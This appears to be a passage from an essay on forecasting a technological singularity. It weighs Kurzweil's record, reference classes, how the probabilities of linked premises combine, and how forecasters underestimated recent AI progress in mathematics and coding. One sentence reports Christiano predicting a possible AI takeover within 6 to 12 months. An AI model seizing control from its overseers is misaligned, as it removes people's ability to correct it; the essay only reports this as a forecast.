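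Assessments of Kurzweil's record differ. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong later had volunteers grade 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they rated only 42% as true or weakly true. His predictions for 2019 did worse, with more than half rated false outright.

People disagree partly about how common a technology has to be before a prediction counts as true. Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text with speech recognition by 2009. The software existed by then, but nearly everyone still typed. He has done better on AI itself. Since 1999 he has expected machines to reach human level by 2029. That date seemed eccentric at the time, but some specialists now expect it to happen sooner. His record supports his forecasts of what machines will be able to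 do more than his forecasts of how soon everyone's life will change.

### Choosing the past cases

People have often promised that a technology would transform everything, and they have usually been wrong. Nuclear power did not make electricity too cheap to meter, and nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives this record as one of the main reasons for scepticism. Extreme events are rare, so a claim that the largest and fastest change in history will happen within a few years needs unusually good evidence.

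The starting probability depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate it. Failed promises suggest a very low figure, while the figure from the great economic transitions depends on how the gaps between them are measured. Farming and industry both arose within the last 12,000 years, or one transition every 6,000 years, which gives any particular century a chance of under 2%. Hanson instead measures the gaps by how much the economy grew, and on that basis another transition could come within a century.

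Researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reached very different estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2100, according to a tournament team quoted by Hadshar. One estimate was 20%, based on how often ambitious research goals succeed. The other was 80%, based on how much computing power AI would need, which was estimated by comparing it with biological brains.

Each class is only a starting point. Solving a famous mathematical problem is evidence that AI differs from a technology that never worked, but it is weaker evidence that AI differs from spaceflight, which went from the first satellite to a Moon landing in 12 years before progress slowed.

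### Multiplying the premises

Sceptics also point out that the claim needs four separate premises: progress accelerates, the acceleration lasts, faster thinking yields faster technology, and the technology changes people. Suppose each has an even chance and they are independent. The chance that all four hold is then

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6%.

A conclusion that depends on several plausible steps can still be unlikely. To use illustrative numbers, if four independent steps each have a 30% chance, the chance that all four happen is below 1%.

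Multiplying the odds of successive stages can also give badly wrong forecasts. In August 2015, Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination the next year. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to survive the later ones.

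The premises of the singularity claim are linked in a similar way. Suppose there is an even chance that great intelligence can get around most obstacles. If it can, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it can't, each has a 10% chance. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is now

½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%.

That is five times the original figure. Counting alternative routes raises the result further. If AI research and the historical trend each had an independent 30% chance of producing the acceleration, the chance that at least one did would be 51%.

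Neither correction can make the whole claim more likely than its least likely premise. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that technology will transform people within a decade cannot give the full claim more than 2%, however confident they are about AI research. The objection is therefore strongest when it focuses on the premise with the least support instead of multiplying probabilities.

### How the sceptics' forecasts have done

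Sceptical forecasts deserve more weight if the people who made them foresaw recent progress in AI, but they mostly did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that were settled by 2025. On the four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

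| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH benchmark (asked in 2022) | Actual result had a 9.3% chance (superforecasters) or 21.4% (specialists) | Well above expectations |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022) | 2.3% or 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Best score on a set of hard coding problems (late 2025) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% almost at once |
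| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 (spring 2026) | About 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Next Millennium Prize problem solved (late 2025) | September 2031 | September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new model reached a coding score the median expert had expected to take five years. The result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader points out there, the set had only 15 problems. The new model solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them.

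Mathematics surprised forecasters even more. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. They put the chance at 60% by 2040 and, according to Aigazine, 20% by 2030, but AI solved one within about a year.

The forecasting site Metaculus did not do much better. The date in the table is the median of 61 people's forecasts for when any Millennium Prize problem would next be solved. The site lists that question beside a similar one from isinlor (2020) about a solution by AI. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required AI to solve a problem alone and a journal to publish the result. In June 2026, three months before AI solved one, the median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Journals are slow, but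 few forecasters can have expected publication to add nine years.

AI has also become good at forecasting faster than some forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that in 2025 Silver thought AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably matched them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster de Neufville, who had doubted a year earlier that language models were suited to forecasting, says he now thinks they are close to the best humans.

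So superforecasters have no special authority on the pace of AI, and the institute's other findings support this conclusion. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Those who were more accurate on short-term questions did not hold different views about long-term risks, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term view to trust. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes a related point, that AI forecasters who succeed on ordinary questions may do less well on unusual ones such as this.

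These mistakes do not make every bold forecast right, because underestimating AI by a few years, or even by ten, is a much smaller error than failing to foresee a 2,000-fold acceleration in technology.

### Predicting the effects

But forecasters have often overestimated technological progress outside computing. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had expected.

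Predictions about AI's practical effects have a similar record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions and rates four of the five settled so far as wrong. In one of the wrong ones, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The one correct prediction was about the Olympiad medal. Five predictions chosen for the attention they attracted are not a fair sample, but the pattern is consistent with stronger evidence from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

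In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of how AI might develop up to 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions mostly held up, including those about chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of the predictions about politics and culture did not hold up. Nardo argues that extending a trend line works well for AI capabilities but poorly for societies, and that societies will increasingly determine what AI changes.

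*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes economists' views as ranging from mass job losses to modest productivity gains at best. Aigazine reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4%. A superforecaster interviewed in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with one city and one regulation after another.

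So far, the growth figures are compatible with that view. US productivity has improved, but far more slowly than AI's performance in mathematics. However, there has been little time to test the sceptics' economic forecasts. The AI systems that surprised forecasters most are only months old, and a technology that takes years to spread would look the same at this stage whether its eventual effects were modest or enormous.

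### The autumn of 2026

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their forecast dates much earlier after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, shifted its dates the most. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI taking over AI research during 2027.

At first, progress was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described little further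 change.

Three months later, everyone in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The group changed its mind because it calculated from METR's report that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. Even under its most aggressive forecast, that had less than a 4% chance of happening. Either the group's model was wrong or the measurement was too high, and the group looked mainly for faults in the model. But METR had said that an overall speedup of 1.3 times would not surprise it, and by the same calculation AI's contribution would be only about 1.24 times. The group's methods point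 to dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them.

Earlier in 2026, Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Reich, thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. He argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas AI developers mainly want methods that work, and many of those come from persistence and from combining known ideas. He thinks, for example, that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because much of what it needed already existed.

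The example supports a faster pace of discovery, but two years is a modest gain. It also leaves out the cost of testing ideas in large training runs, which may limit AI research more than a shortage of ideas does. Patel also defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is far less than Chalmers meant by the word.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, went further and predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a provisional 65% chance (*Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, 2026). Legg means AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, a much lower bar than superintelligence. He had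 favoured a date around 2028 for well over a decade, so his forecast moved less than the others.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. These forecasters read the same report, saw the same mathematical results and talked to one another, so their forecasts are not four or five independent pieces of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has not given new dates since the spring. Its next round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes and cybercrime.

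### What would follow superintelligence

Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive is different from forecasting when it would produce thousands of years of progress. Mowshowitz distinguishes when an AI system gains a certain ability from when it affects the physical world. Williams distinguishes three claims: that AI will soon speed up its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. His examples of the last claim include a century of technological progress in a decade. That is a much smaller acceleration than thousands of years of progress in a short time, but he still counts it among the views that sceptics doubt.

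The evidence from autumn 2026 bears mostly on the first two claims. METR's pilot shows how much forecasters still disagree about the third. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within one year. The superforecasters gave each event less than a 0.5% chance, while the experts gave each more than 18%. When METR asked them to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times faster, both groups raised their estimates, but the gap between them did not close. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived and would cause enormous change. The superforecasters expected technical and physical barriers, and human intervention, to limit that change.

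Williams leans towards the sceptics but thinks their best arguments concern only speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than its advocates expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual. He adds that none of these arguments is decisive, so people who make decisions about AI have to allow for the sceptics being wrong. After the results of 2026, it is hard to justify near-certainty that AI won't take over most AI research within a few years. It is much easier to justify doubting that factories, clinical trials and human bodies would then change thousands of times faster.
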